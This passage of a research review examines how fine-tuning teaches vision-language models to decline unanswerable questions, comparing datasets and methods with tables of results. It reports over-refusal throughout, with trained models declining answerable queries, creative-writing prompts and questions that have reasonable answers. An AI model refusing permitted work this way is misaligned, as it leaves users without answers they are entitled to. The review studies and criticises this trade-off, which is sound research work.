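| Preference optimization | CertainlyUncertain and MMInstruction | 66.95% | 70.31% | 0.75 |

After SFT, the model trained on CertainlyUncertain is 16 points more accurate than the one trained on the ordinary LLaVA data. The LLaVA data left the model slightly worse than no fine-tuning, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. LRV, an instruction dataset meant to reduce hallucination, did worse still, even though it includes instructions about objects absent from the image. Training on absent objects is apparently not enough to teach abstention.

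R-tuning helps separate the effect of refusals from the effect of the questions. It replaces the reference answer with a refusal wherever the untuned model got the question wrong. On the LLaVA data, this produces a training set with refusals but no questions designed to be unanswerable. Accuracy was 67.11%, 4.5 points above plain SFT on the same data but well below the 78.59% from CertainlyUncertain. Most of the gain therefore seems to need unanswerable questions of the right kind. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how many refusals R-tuning created.

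On CertainlyUncertain itself, SFT is only a third of a point more accurate than R-tuning, and R-tuning has the higher F1. Chandu and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches refusals better than the alternatives, but these results don't show that it does so better than R-tuning.

Their conclusion is better supported for preference optimization. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two candidate answers, and took both answers from each contrastive pair. This improved accuracy over the untuned model by a little over a third as much as SFT did and left the calibration error almost unchanged. Adding MMInstruction, a general set of preference data, made the result worse.

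The probability threshold is the method that requires the least compute. Chandu and colleagues searched for the best threshold separately for each part of the data, which if anything favours this baseline, but it still gained only 3 points. On temporal and ambiguous questions, it lowered accuracy from 63.35% to 62.54%. Qwen-VL-Chat's confidence is evidently a poor indicator of whether such a question has an answer.

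### How much of the gain is learning the dataset's conventions

SFT also helped most on those two types, temporal and ambiguous, which depend more on wording and the dataset's own rules than on looking at the picture. Compared with the LLaVA data, CertainlyUncertain raised accuracy on these two types by 18.8 points, from 62.55% to 81.38%. On the other three types (knowledge, complexity and removed objects), the gain was 14.1 points, from 62.65% to 76.70%.

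GPT-4V's scores suggest the same thing. On a sample of 100 questions per type, it scored 78.60% on the three types that include removed objects, slightly better than the fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat. On temporal and ambiguous questions it scored only 61.25%, about 20 points below the fine-tuned model. Qwen-VL-Chat probably learned when a refusal is correct in CertainlyUncertain, while GPT-4V, without that training, had to guess. This is more likely than a much smaller model becoming that much better at judging what a photograph can show. Learning this convention is useful if users share it, but it isn't the same as noticing missing evidence. The gain on the other three types is harder to explain this way, though some shortcuts may contribute to it.

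The effect is larger for LLaVA-1.5. The released 7B model, which was tuned on the LLaVA instruction data, was 48.61% accurate. When Chandu and colleagues repeated that tuning with CertainlyUncertain added, accuracy rose to 79.46%. The 13B model improved from 48.95% to 80.20%, so nearly doubling the model's size made almost no difference. They did not test adding only the answerable half of CertainlyUncertain, so we can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of another 76,600 ordinary questions. Ordinary questions are unlikely to account for the 31-point gain, given how little they helped Qwen-VL-Chat.

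Training reduced calibration error, as the abstract claims, for Qwen-VL-Chat and for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on CertainlyUncertain alone, whose error fell from 0.62 to 0.41. But when LLaVA was trained on both datasets, the 7B model's error was 0.64 and the 13B model's stayed at 0.47. LLaVA's F1 scores are less dependable than its accuracies, because the paper reports an F1 of 52.71% for LLaVA-1.5-7B in one table and 33.77% in another, with an accuracy of 47.46% in both.

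The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the answerable half of this split. If the F1 score treats refusals as the positive class, the reported scores imply that Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on the answerable questions was somewhere between roughly 57% and 78% before tuning, and between about 57% and 83% after SFT on CertainlyUncertain. Accuracy on those questions could therefore have risen or fallen, and only tests made up of ordinary questions can show which.

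### Gains and losses on other tests

Chandu and colleagues ran the same models on seven other datasets. "CU" in the table stands for CertainlyUncertain, and the LLaVA-data columns are the control.

| Test | Qwen: LLaVA data | Qwen: CU only | Qwen: both | LLaVA-1.5-7B: LLaVA data | LLaVA-1.5-7B: CU only | LLaVA-1.5-7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, accuracy | 38.01 | 60.65 | 59.70 | 36.57 | 47.71 | 49.12 |
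| TDIUC "absurd", accuracy | 93.18 | 99.64 | 99.20 | 47.36 | 95.36 | 98.70 |
| MMHal-Bench, overall score | 2.83 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 2.56 | 2.43 | 2.66 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination ratio (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| POPE, F1 | 85.61 | 86.31 | 85.78 | 86.06 | 73.62 | 88.05 |
| AMBER | 86.80 | 81.30 | 85.90 | 84.60 | 78.80 | 86.60 |
| VizWiz | 65.61 | 68.40 | 67.44 | 51.87 | 54.10 | 54.40 |
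| VQA v2 | 77.26 | 69.77 | 77.32 | 76.94 | 49.95 | 77.37 |

The clearest gains are on UNK-VQA, where adding CertainlyUncertain to the LLaVA data raised accuracy by 21.7 points for Qwen-VL-Chat and 12.6 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B. UNK-VQA also includes answerable questions, so a model can't get this gain just by refusing everything. The better of the two mixed-data models still gets four in ten questions wrong. The rise on TDIUC from 47.36% to 98.70% is larger but less meaningful, because every question in the TDIUC category tested is unanswerable and a model that always refused would score 100%.

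Results on the hallucination tests were mixed. Qwen-VL-Chat's hallucination ratio on MMHal-Bench fell from 0.42 to 0.39, but the test has only 96 questions, so the drop amounts to about three of them, and the model's overall score got slightly worse. On POPE, mixed data helped LLaVA-1.5-7B by 2 points and made almost no difference to Qwen-VL-Chat. On AMBER, which asks about objects, their attributes and the relations between them, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 87.70% before any fine-tuning. Every training set lowered that score, and CertainlyUncertain alone lowered it the most. Chandu and colleagues suspect that their data lacks refusals for questions about the attributes and relations of absent objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B also lost almost 6 points on AMBER with CertainlyUncertain alone, but gained 2 with both datasets.

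VQA v2 is the best check on over-abstention here because it consists of ordinary questions, and models fine-tuned on CertainlyUncertain alone do badly on it. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 7.5 points lower than with the LLaVA data, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 27 points. But for LLaVA-1.5-7B, CertainlyUncertain replaced all of the usual instruction tuning, so part of the loss probably comes from the model never learning to give the short answers that VQA v2 expects. The paper doesn't separate this effect from unnecessary refusals.

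Mixing in the LLaVA data eliminates the loss for both models. This is strong evidence for curated data, since the mixed-data models abstain far better than the control and answer ordinary questions just as well. But the abstract's claim that performance on standard benchmarks is maintained applies only to the mixture. VQA v2 was also a source for CertainlyUncertain, so its questions resemble the training data, and the loss may be larger on less familiar kinds of questions.

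Each model's VizWiz score improved by about 2 points. The scoring converts any refusal to the label "unanswerable", so the gain may come entirely from the unanswerable questions.

### Multiple-choice questions without a valid answer

Miyai and colleagues used far less data, fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT with LoRA on 10,000 examples. They tested it on MM-UPD, where dual accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model succeeds on both versions of it. The instruction in the table is a prompt sentence telling the model to choose "None of the above" if every option is wrong, or to report that the image is irrelevant.

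| Type of question | 13B, untuned | 13B, instruction | 13B, fine-tuned | 34B, untuned | 34B, instruction | 34B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option deleted | 18.3% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% |
| Options from another question | 31.4% | 57.8% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.3% |
| Random image | 29.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 53.4% | 72.5% | 70.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the 13B model's dual accuracy by 29 to 30 points and the 34B model's by 11 to 17. A single instruction achieved much of that gain without training. It brought the 13B model's score for incompatible options to within 2.2 points of fine-tuning, and for the 34B model it beat fine-tuning on random images.

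Questions with the correct option deleted remained the hardest after training, particularly those about program code, which the models almost never declined to answer. Scoring is lenient on this type, since giving the deleted answer also counts as correct. For example, a model that answers "red" for the railway photograph when the options are blue, green and yellow is marked correct because its answer rejects all three options, even though it hasn't abstained.

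Miyai and colleagues also trained the 34B model on ordinary questions and only one type of unanswerable question. The table gives the dual accuracy for each test type.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Correct option deleted | Options from another question | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.2% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct option deleted | 66.5% | 72.9% | 51.7% |
| Options from another question | 45.2% | 74.4% | 26.7% |
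| Random image | 52.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

All three training sets helped with incompatible options, which are easy to spot. On the other question types, the model improved only if it had trained on that type. Training on incompatible options lowered its dual accuracy on the other types and halved it on random images. Incompatible options can be recognized from the text, so the model may have learned to refuse when the options make no sense and to answer whenever they do, regardless of the image.

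After training on random images, the model handled 95.8% of the mismatched pictures correctly but only 73.6% of the pairs. Since it failed only on the mismatched picture in at most 4.2% of the pairs, it answered at most 77.8% of the ordinary versions correctly. The untuned model reached 80.9% on the same ordinary questions with a prompt designed for them. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at least 3 points compared with the best available prompt, a modest loss next to the 20-point gain in dual accuracy.

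The size of that loss depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the training set. Miyai and colleagues compared sets in which two thirds, 40%, 30% or none of the questions were unanswerable. A larger share improved performance on unanswerable questions and reduced it on ordinary ones. The set with none serves as a control because its ordinary questions have the same source and format as the curated data. Training on it gave worse results on unanswerable questions, as we would expect if curated data helps. The researchers chose 40% as the best compromise, apparently by comparing scores on MM-UPD itself, so the final results may be slightly inflated.

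### Declining only part of a query

Real queries often have an answerable part, so refusing them outright is a failure. KoNA tests whether a model can decline selectively. Each example has a query with one thing to decline, a compound query that adds something answerable, and a version in which everything is answerable. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the training and test queries, and crowd workers checked the test queries.

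Two of KoNA's five categories call for abstention in this report's sense. One covers details that can't be seen in the image, such as the brand name on the spice jar, and the other covers assumptions that the image can't confirm, such as how two people are related. The remaining three cover false premises, tasks that the model can't perform and safety refusals. A response to a compound query counts as correct only if it declines the right part and answers the rest accurately. GPT-5-mini judges the responses, and it agreed with people on 94.8% of decisions across 640 responses.

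Kim, Jang and Kim first used SFT on 1,000 compound queries, 100 queries that should only be declined, and 100 fully answerable ones. They then trained on 100 more examples with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the two stages separately, and the first two results for each model are for compound queries.

| Training | InternVL3-2B: hidden detail | InternVL3-2B: unconfirmed assumption | InternVL3-2B: fully answerable | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: hidden detail | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: unconfirmed assumption | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: fully answerable |
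|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 12% | 77% | 27% | 16% | 73% |
| SFT without fully answerable examples | 90% | 92% | 38% | 92% | 91% | 53% |
| SFT | 88% | 86% | 60% | 83% | 86% | 64% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 88% | 93% | 70% | 87% | 89% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on only 1,200 examples raised InternVL3-2B's score on hidden details from 22% to 88%. Success here also requires answering the other part of the query correctly, so the model can't have achieved this by refusing everything. This is probably the most impressive result for SFT on curated data, but the training also lowered scores on fully answerable queries, by 17 points for InternVL3-2B and 9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The paper's summary that performance was largely maintained describes the models after GRPO.

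The row without fully answerable examples shows how the loss arises. If every compound query in training contains something to decline, a model can learn that all compound queries do. Under this training, InternVL3-2B's score on fully answerable queries fell to 38%. Including fully answerable examples, which make up only 8% of the SFT set, brought it back to 60%. These examples have the same structure as the queries with something to decline, so the model had to find some other difference between them. A larger share of them might well have reduced the remaining loss without reinforcement learning.

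Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions that can't be answered from the image. For InternVL3-2B after SFT, the 66-point gain on hidden details outweighs the 17-point loss only if such questions make up more than about 20% of the total. The break-even share is about 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After GRPO, it falls to about 10% for InternVL3-2B and 3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All these break-even shares count every kind of error equally.

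Fine-tuning seems to harm performance mainly on queries that resemble the training data. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, InternVL3-2B scored 79% before and after both stages of training, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 83% to 84%. Some failures are subtler than a refusal. One trained model's answer about the spice jar correctly identified the brand name as unreadable but left out the jar's shape.

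The KoNA experiments include no model fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, so the gains are measured against the untuned models. Such a control would be useful, but the experiments on CertainlyUncertain and MM-UPD make it unlikely that 1,200 ordinary examples would have had a similar effect. A more serious doubt is how much of the improvement is specific to KoNA's style of question. On KoNA's own single-part queries, averaged over all five categories, training raised accuracy from 25% to 92% for InternVL3-2B and from 29% to 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Kim, Jang and Kim also tested the fully trained models on original questions from MM-UPD, where accuracy rose less, from 37% to 57% for InternVL3-2B and from 43% to 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

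## Training labels fitted to what one model knows

CertainlyUncertain, UNK-VQA and KoNA give a question the same target response whichever model trains on it. This works for "Where is she going?", which no model can answer from the photograph, but not for "When did the station open?", which a model should answer only if it knows the date. If the target is the date, a model that doesn't know it learns to state a year it has no basis for, and will probably do the same for other stations. Some researchers therefore write the labels only after testing the model they are about to train.

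### Turning a model's errors into refusal targets

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed this idea for text-only models. They asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. Every target kept the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Later versions of R-tuning, including one for VLMs, ask several times and replace the answer to a failed question with a refusal:

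1. Sample several answers to each training question, often ten, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Check each answer against the reference. The share of correct answers estimates how well the model knows this fact.
3. Keep the reference answer as the target if the share reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, replace it with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the same model on the relabelled data with the ordinary SFT loss.

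Suppose the station opened in 1897. One VLM, asked ten times, outputs 1897 six times. Its score of 0.6 is below a threshold of 0.7, so its target becomes "I don't know". A second VLM outputs 1897 nine times, so its target remains 1897.

The first model's most common answer was correct, so without the randomness it would probably have said 1897. Training it to decline loses that correct answer. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept it, but would also have kept more answers that are wrong nearly half the time. The right threshold depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, it is 0.7 if a wrong answer loses about 2.3 times as many points as a correct one gains.

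Ten samples also give a noisy estimate, so many labels near the threshold are close to random. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time will get fewer than seven out of ten right in about 35% of tests. A model that answers correctly 60% of the time will get seven or more right in about 38% of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that labels questions without checking whether the answers are correct. It samples ten answers per question and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". In eight of twelve comparisons, the resulting model was better than the original version at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. But the variant can't catch errors that a model makes consistently, because a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times would count as sure.

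### Visual-Idk and InBoL

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the ten-sample procedure to VLMs, using questions from InfoSeek, a dataset about obscure entities shown in photographs. They first used a stronger VLM to remove questions with unclear images, imprecise reference answers or no need for outside knowledge, so that most remaining failures should come from missing knowledge rather than misread images. The resulting dataset, Visual-Idk, uses a threshold of 0.7 and has 20,000 training and 3,000 test questions, about 60% "known" and 40% "unknown".

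They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on these labels and then tried three kinds of preference optimization, which trained the model to avoid refusing known questions and to avoid its own wrong answers to unknown ones. The table shows the 7B model's results as percentages of all test questions, so the columns for refusals can't exceed 40%. The truthful rate is the sum of the two columns before it. "Prompted" means the model also received two worked examples and an instruction to say when it didn't know.

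| Training | Correct | Unknown, refused | Truthful rate | Prompted: correct | Prompted: unknown, refused | Prompted: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 |

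Without prompting, SFT raised the share of unknown questions that the model refused from under 5% to 82%, but it also reduced the model's correct answers by a quarter. The 13B model refused almost every unknown question after SFT, while its share of correct answers fell from 49.9% to 34.4%. This means that models of both sizes refused or wrongly answered at least 43% of the known questions after SFT.

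The abstract reports that the truthful rate improved from 57.9% to 67.3%, but the second figure is for the CPO model. SFT reached 64.4% with the same prompt, and it lowered the 13B model's prompted rate from 69.4% to 67.3%. However, Song and colleagues understate SFT's result when they call ORPO's unprompted 60.0% the leading score for the 7B model, since their table gives SFT 67.1%.

Preference optimization mostly preserved correct answers by refusing less often. If training started from the SFT model, as the paper reports, DPO cut the share of unknown questions refused from 82% back to 14%, and ORPO cut it to 35%. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

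The labels seem to be a rough guide to what the model can do. Although 60% of the test questions are labelled known, the untuned 7B model answered only 45.8% of all questions correctly, so it must have failed at least 24% of the known ones. Different prompts for sampling and testing could explain some of these failures.

Song and colleagues also claim that the trained model recognizes the limits of its knowledge instead of repeating a memorized refusal. They forced the model to produce "I don't know" and measured the average log-probability per token. ORPO training raised this from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The refusal became more likely on both kinds of question, and the gap between them grew only from 0.08 to 0.13, a small change in the right direction. They did not run this test on the SFT model, so whether SFT has the same effect is unknown.

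InBoL, an earlier method for VLMs, addresses missing evidence as well as missing knowledge. *Drawing the Line* (2024), which introduced it, separates an extrinsic boundary (what the input shows) from an intrinsic one (what the model knows). The method generates unanswerable questions for the extrinsic boundary and samples the model's answers for the intrinsic one. SFT leaves out questions with mixed results, like the station with six correct answers out of ten. This reduces the training data but avoids the labels most likely to be wrong. A preference-optimization stage follows SFT.

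### Why relabelled data makes models refuse too much

The loss of correct answers also occurs in text-only models. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA. The paper proposes two causes, and all of its experiments use text-only models.

They call one cause static conflict, in which similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model gets one station's opening date right seven times out of ten and the next station's six times out of ten. It probably represents the two questions almost identically, yet it is trained to answer one and refuse the other. The earlier calculation with the SFT loss showed that a model that can't tell two groups apart learns to refuse both at their combined refusal rate. The relabelled training sets in these experiments had four refusals for every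 answer, which would push that rate towards 80%. This mix probably contributed to the over-abstention.

To look for such conflicts, Zhu and colleagues counted how many refusal questions had a near-duplicate among the answer questions, meaning that the model's final-layer representations of the two had a cosine similarity above 0.97. The overlap was substantial, and it shrank when they also used the model's certainty to choose examples. For open questions, they measured certainty by how similar the ten sampled answers were to each other.

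The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. It argues that a small change in the representation can make the probability of the correct answer jump, while certainty changes smoothly. But that probability also changes smoothly, as the paper's own gradient formula implies. The label jumps because it depends on a threshold. Certainty more likely helps because the paper takes examples from the two extremes, which leaves out the ambiguous cases in the middle.

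The other cause, dynamic conflict, arises because the labels describe the model before training, and training changes the model. If fine-tuning makes it better at recalling dates, it may become able to recall when the station opened while its label is still "I don't know". To measure this, the researchers ran a "rehearsal", fine-tuning the model only on questions it already answered reliably and then retesting it on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct improved on 69% of the questions for which it had given the correct option less than a 50% probability.

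That figure may overstate the problem. On TriviaQA, the corresponding share is only 12% to 23%, depending on the amount of rehearsal, based on counts in the paper's appendix. Any improvement also counts, even a rise in probability from 20% to 21%, which wouldn't make the refusal label wrong. The share of questions that crossed the labelling threshold would be a better measure.

Their remedy, CRaFT, changes which examples enter the training set:

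1. It discards failed questions on which the model improved during the rehearsal.
2. Among the remaining failed questions, it gives refusal targets to those with the least certain answers.
3. Among the questions that the model answered correctly, it keeps those with the most certain answers.
4. It fine-tunes the original model on the result.

The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in percent. The refusals are what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

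| Training | MMLU: correct | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: refused | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Relabelling by correctness | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

The model refuses more often with CRaFT than with plain relabelling, although the paper presents CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT produced fewer correct answers in seven of eight comparisons, and also fewer wrong answers in seven of eight. The extra refusals are fairly well targeted. On MMLU, about a quarter of the answers that the plainly relabelled model gave were wrong, but slightly more than half of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers. CRaFT scores higher on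 both datasets if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 0.9 times the reward for a correct one, a condition that many uses easily meet. CRaFT is therefore a better way to make a model cautious, but it doesn't restore the correct answers that relabelling loses.

Refusal targets may not account for all of that loss. On TriviaQA, ordinary SFT without refusals cut correct answers from 66.8% to 55.0%, a drop more than half as large as the one after relabelling. If a study compares a relabelled model only with the untuned one, its estimate of the harm from refusals will therefore tend to include harm from fine-tuning itself.

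CRaFT also tends to leave out questions that the model gets wrong very consistently, because it prioritizes failed questions with uncertain answers. A user is unlikely to notice these consistent errors, and a confidence threshold misses them too.

### Grading knowledge and rewriting answers

Two text-only papers from 2026 move away from a simple division into known and unknown questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers and uses the share of correct ones, $k$, to set how strongly each example counts in the loss:

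$$w=\frac{5k+1}{6}$$

An example the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of one sixth. The lower weight reduces how much the model is trained to give answers it has no basis for. When all five answers are wrong, the target is the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. An operator can suppress the token to turn this mixed response into an ordinary answer.

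The table compares this method with R-tuning on Llama 3.2-3B. Ideally, the model would flag every wrong answer and no correct ones. Uniform weighting uses the new labels but counts all examples equally.

| Test set | Correct answers flagged: R-tuning | Correct answers flagged: uniform | Correct answers flagged: weighted | Wrong answers flagged: R-tuning | Wrong answers flagged: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
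| HaluEval (general) | 50.2% | 22.3% | 11.4% | 89.5% | 56.1% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75.3% | 41.8% | 21.6% | 89.6% | 51.1% |
| SciQ (science) | 44.4% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 73.7% | 22.2% |

Knowledge weighting greatly reduces needless doubt, and overall accuracy stays within about two points of R-tuning's. Most of the improvement appears before any weighting is applied, apparently because of the stricter rule that flags a question only after five failures. But the model also flags far fewer of its errors, and on SciQ it gives almost four in five of its wrong answers without warning.

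A long response can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tests individual claims. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger language model splits each target response into claims and writes five questions about every factual one. The model being trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

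Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 3,468 instruction examples and asked for biographies of 500 people. A fact-checking pipeline found that 56.2% of its claims were supported after training with Recall Rewrite, compared with 36.0% after standard SFT on the original responses. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The model trained with Recall Rewrite also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them creative writing tasks, where a lack of factual knowledge is a weak reason to refuse.

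A controlled experiment in the same paper gives the best evidence that fitting targets to the model matters. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only whether the model knew the factual claims in the answers. When it knew all of them, the trained model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it refused 13, and when it knew none, it refused 4. The difference must come from the answers, and training a model to state facts it doesn't know apparently makes the refusal examples much less effective.

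The three sets differed in the number of claims per answer, and the experiment covers one small text-only model. If the result holds for VLMs, though, the answerable half of a curated dataset needs as much care as the refusals. Neither CertainlyUncertain nor UNK-VQA checks whether the model knows the answers in that half.

### Questions that no model could answer

Testing a model can show that its answer doesn't match the reference, but not why. The VLM may lack the fact or may have misread the sign, and the refusal target is the same in both cases. More seriously, testing can't show whether the image supports an answer that does match. For the question about the messy boat, the picture doesn't support even the reference answer, "Just got back". A model that guesses this answer eight times out of ten would pass the threshold, and training would then reinforce the guess.

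If the dataset instead marks the question as unanswerable, the model should abstain however consistent its guesses are. But a person or a generating model has to supply that label, as in the curated approach. Sampling can't replace that step, which is a good reason for InBoL's separate supply of unanswerable questions. This limit also fits the results on CertainlyUncertain, where R-tuning on ordinary data helped much less than training on purpose-built unanswerable questions.

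A model could still learn a general habit of noticing when it has no basis for an answer, as Zhang and colleagues argue in calling refusal a "meta-skill". Their LLaMA-7B model, trained with R-tuning, refused 99.2% of the unanswerable questions in NEC, a text-only test about invented concepts, compared with 20.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But this comparison leaves out the answerable questions. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* applied R-tuning to Llama 3.2-3B, the model expressed doubt about all of the unanswerable NEC questions and 94% of the answerable ones. For that model, at least, the high refusal rate mostly reflects a habit of expressing doubt about almost every question.

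The knowledge-weighted model was more selective on NEC, flagging 67% of the unanswerable questions and 50% of the answerable ones. On SelfAware, another text-only test, it did worse than random flagging, with 42% of the answerable questions flagged and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. This is probably because its training associated doubt with obscure facts, and a question can be unanswerable without being about anything obscure, such as "Where is she going?"

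For VLMs, the closest evidence comes from unanswerable VizWiz photographs. SFT on Visual-Idk raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on them from about 84% to 95.6%, even though Song and colleagues had removed unclear images from the training data. The model may have learned to notice missing evidence, or it may have become more cautious in general. This test can't distinguish the two, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. General caution would also explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fewer Visual-Idk questions correctly after the same training.

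## Whether a higher refusal rate means better abstention

A high refusal rate on unanswerable questions doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to notice missing evidence, so Suresh and colleagues also examined what the refusals contained. SFT on 10,000 examples raised the refusal rate from 13.9% to 87.7% for InternVL3-2B, from 26.6% to 90.3% for InternVL3-8B and from 34.7% to 94.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test set had 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images that were not in the training data.

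The questions come from *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of four types of questions written by large VLMs. Context-dependent questions, such as why some elephants have gathered by the water, need information from outside the image. The second type relies on a false premise, such as a blizzard that the image doesn't show, and the third refers vaguely to "the thing". The fourth type is subjective or philosophical.

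Zhu, Duan and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. This filter selects hard questions, but it also favours questions that do have a reasonable answer. One example is "What is the purpose of the item on the table?" Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified a vintage phone and explained what such phones were for. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the question doesn't say which item it means.

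Subjective and philosophical questions are the largest group in the test, with 305 of the 900. One MoHoBench question is whether a giraffe standing alone prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging, and it's not clear that refusing is better than a thoughtful reply. InternVL3-2B refused only 1.3% of this group before training. After SFT it attempted only 111 of the 900 questions, so it must have refused at least 194 of the 305. More than a quarter of its additional refusals were therefore on questions where declining is partly a matter of taste.

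### Refusals that also answer

A language model, Qwen3.5, labelled each response as an attempted answer (even if hedged) or as one of three kinds of refusal: evidence-based, safety-based or generic (no clear reason). Evidence-based refusals include those that point to an unsupported premise or ambiguous wording.

The judge separately flagged mixed responses, which refuse a question and then answer it anyway. For example, a model asked where the woman on the railway platform is going might reply (this response is invented): "I cannot answer this because the image does not show her destination. She is on her way to the airport to catch a flight." The first sentence is a good refusal, but the second gives the user a baseless answer. If the second sentence had only described her suitcase and the red train, the response would be an ordinary refusal.

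Before training, about 2% of each model's responses were mixed. After SFT, the share rose to 27.9% for InternVL3-2B, 17.1% for InternVL3-8B and 17.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding an instruction to refuse when evidence is lacking raised it further to 30.8% for InternVL3-2B and 22.8% for InternVL3-8B, but lowered it to 14.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Many of these mixed responses count towards the refusal rate. The written definition of an attempted answer includes responses that also contain refusal language, so all mixed responses should have that label. But after SFT, InternVL3-2B gave 251 mixed responses, and only 111 of its responses are labelled "attempted answer". The judge must therefore have labelled at least 140 mixed responses as refusals.

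The paper doesn't report how many mixed responses have each label, but its totals give a range for the number of clean refusals, meaning those with no attempted answer. InternVL3-2B had 789 refusals after SFT. At least 140 of its 251 mixed responses were among them, so between 538 and 649 refusals were clean. Its clean refusal rate was therefore between 60% and 72%, well below the reported 87.7%. The range is 73% to 83% for InternVL3-8B and 77% to 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

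Even the low end of each range is more than 42 points above the same model's refusal rate before training, so SFT did produce a large gain in clean refusals. Suresh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by leaving out every question on which either version of the model gave a mixed response, which yields gains of 72, 68 and 64 points. That method is somewhat generous, since mixed responses should arguably count as failures.

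### Whether the stated reasons are sound

Almost every refusal after SFT cited a problem with the evidence. For InternVL3-2B, all 789 refusals did, compared with 77 of 125 before training. A model can learn to give such reasons just by imitating its training targets, so this increase doesn't by itself show that the model is better at recognizing what is missing.

The original MoHoBench experiments give some grounds for this worry. Zhu, Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the explanation in each refusal from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 reserved for refusals that explain nothing. GPT-4o also rated the overall helpfulness of every response. MMMU is a separate test of university-level questions with images.

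| Model and training | Refused | Explanation | Helpfulness | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-2B, none | 14.3% | 6.52 | 5.68 | 42.3% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, SFT | 98.7% | 3.56 | 6.91 | 41.4% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, DPO | 89.5% | 6.75 | 4.69 | 42.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, none | 13.1% | 5.10 | 3.97 | 53.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, SFT | 95.7% | 3.32 | 6.97 | 51.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, DPO | 96.9% | 4.88 | 3.72 | 52.6% |

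SFT made the explanations much worse by this measure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 6.99 to 3.10. Some decline is expected, because the score covers only refusals and an untuned model mostly refuses questions whose flaws are easy to explain. But InternVL2.5-2B refused almost as often after DPO without any decline in its score, so a high refusal rate doesn't have to come with poor explanations.

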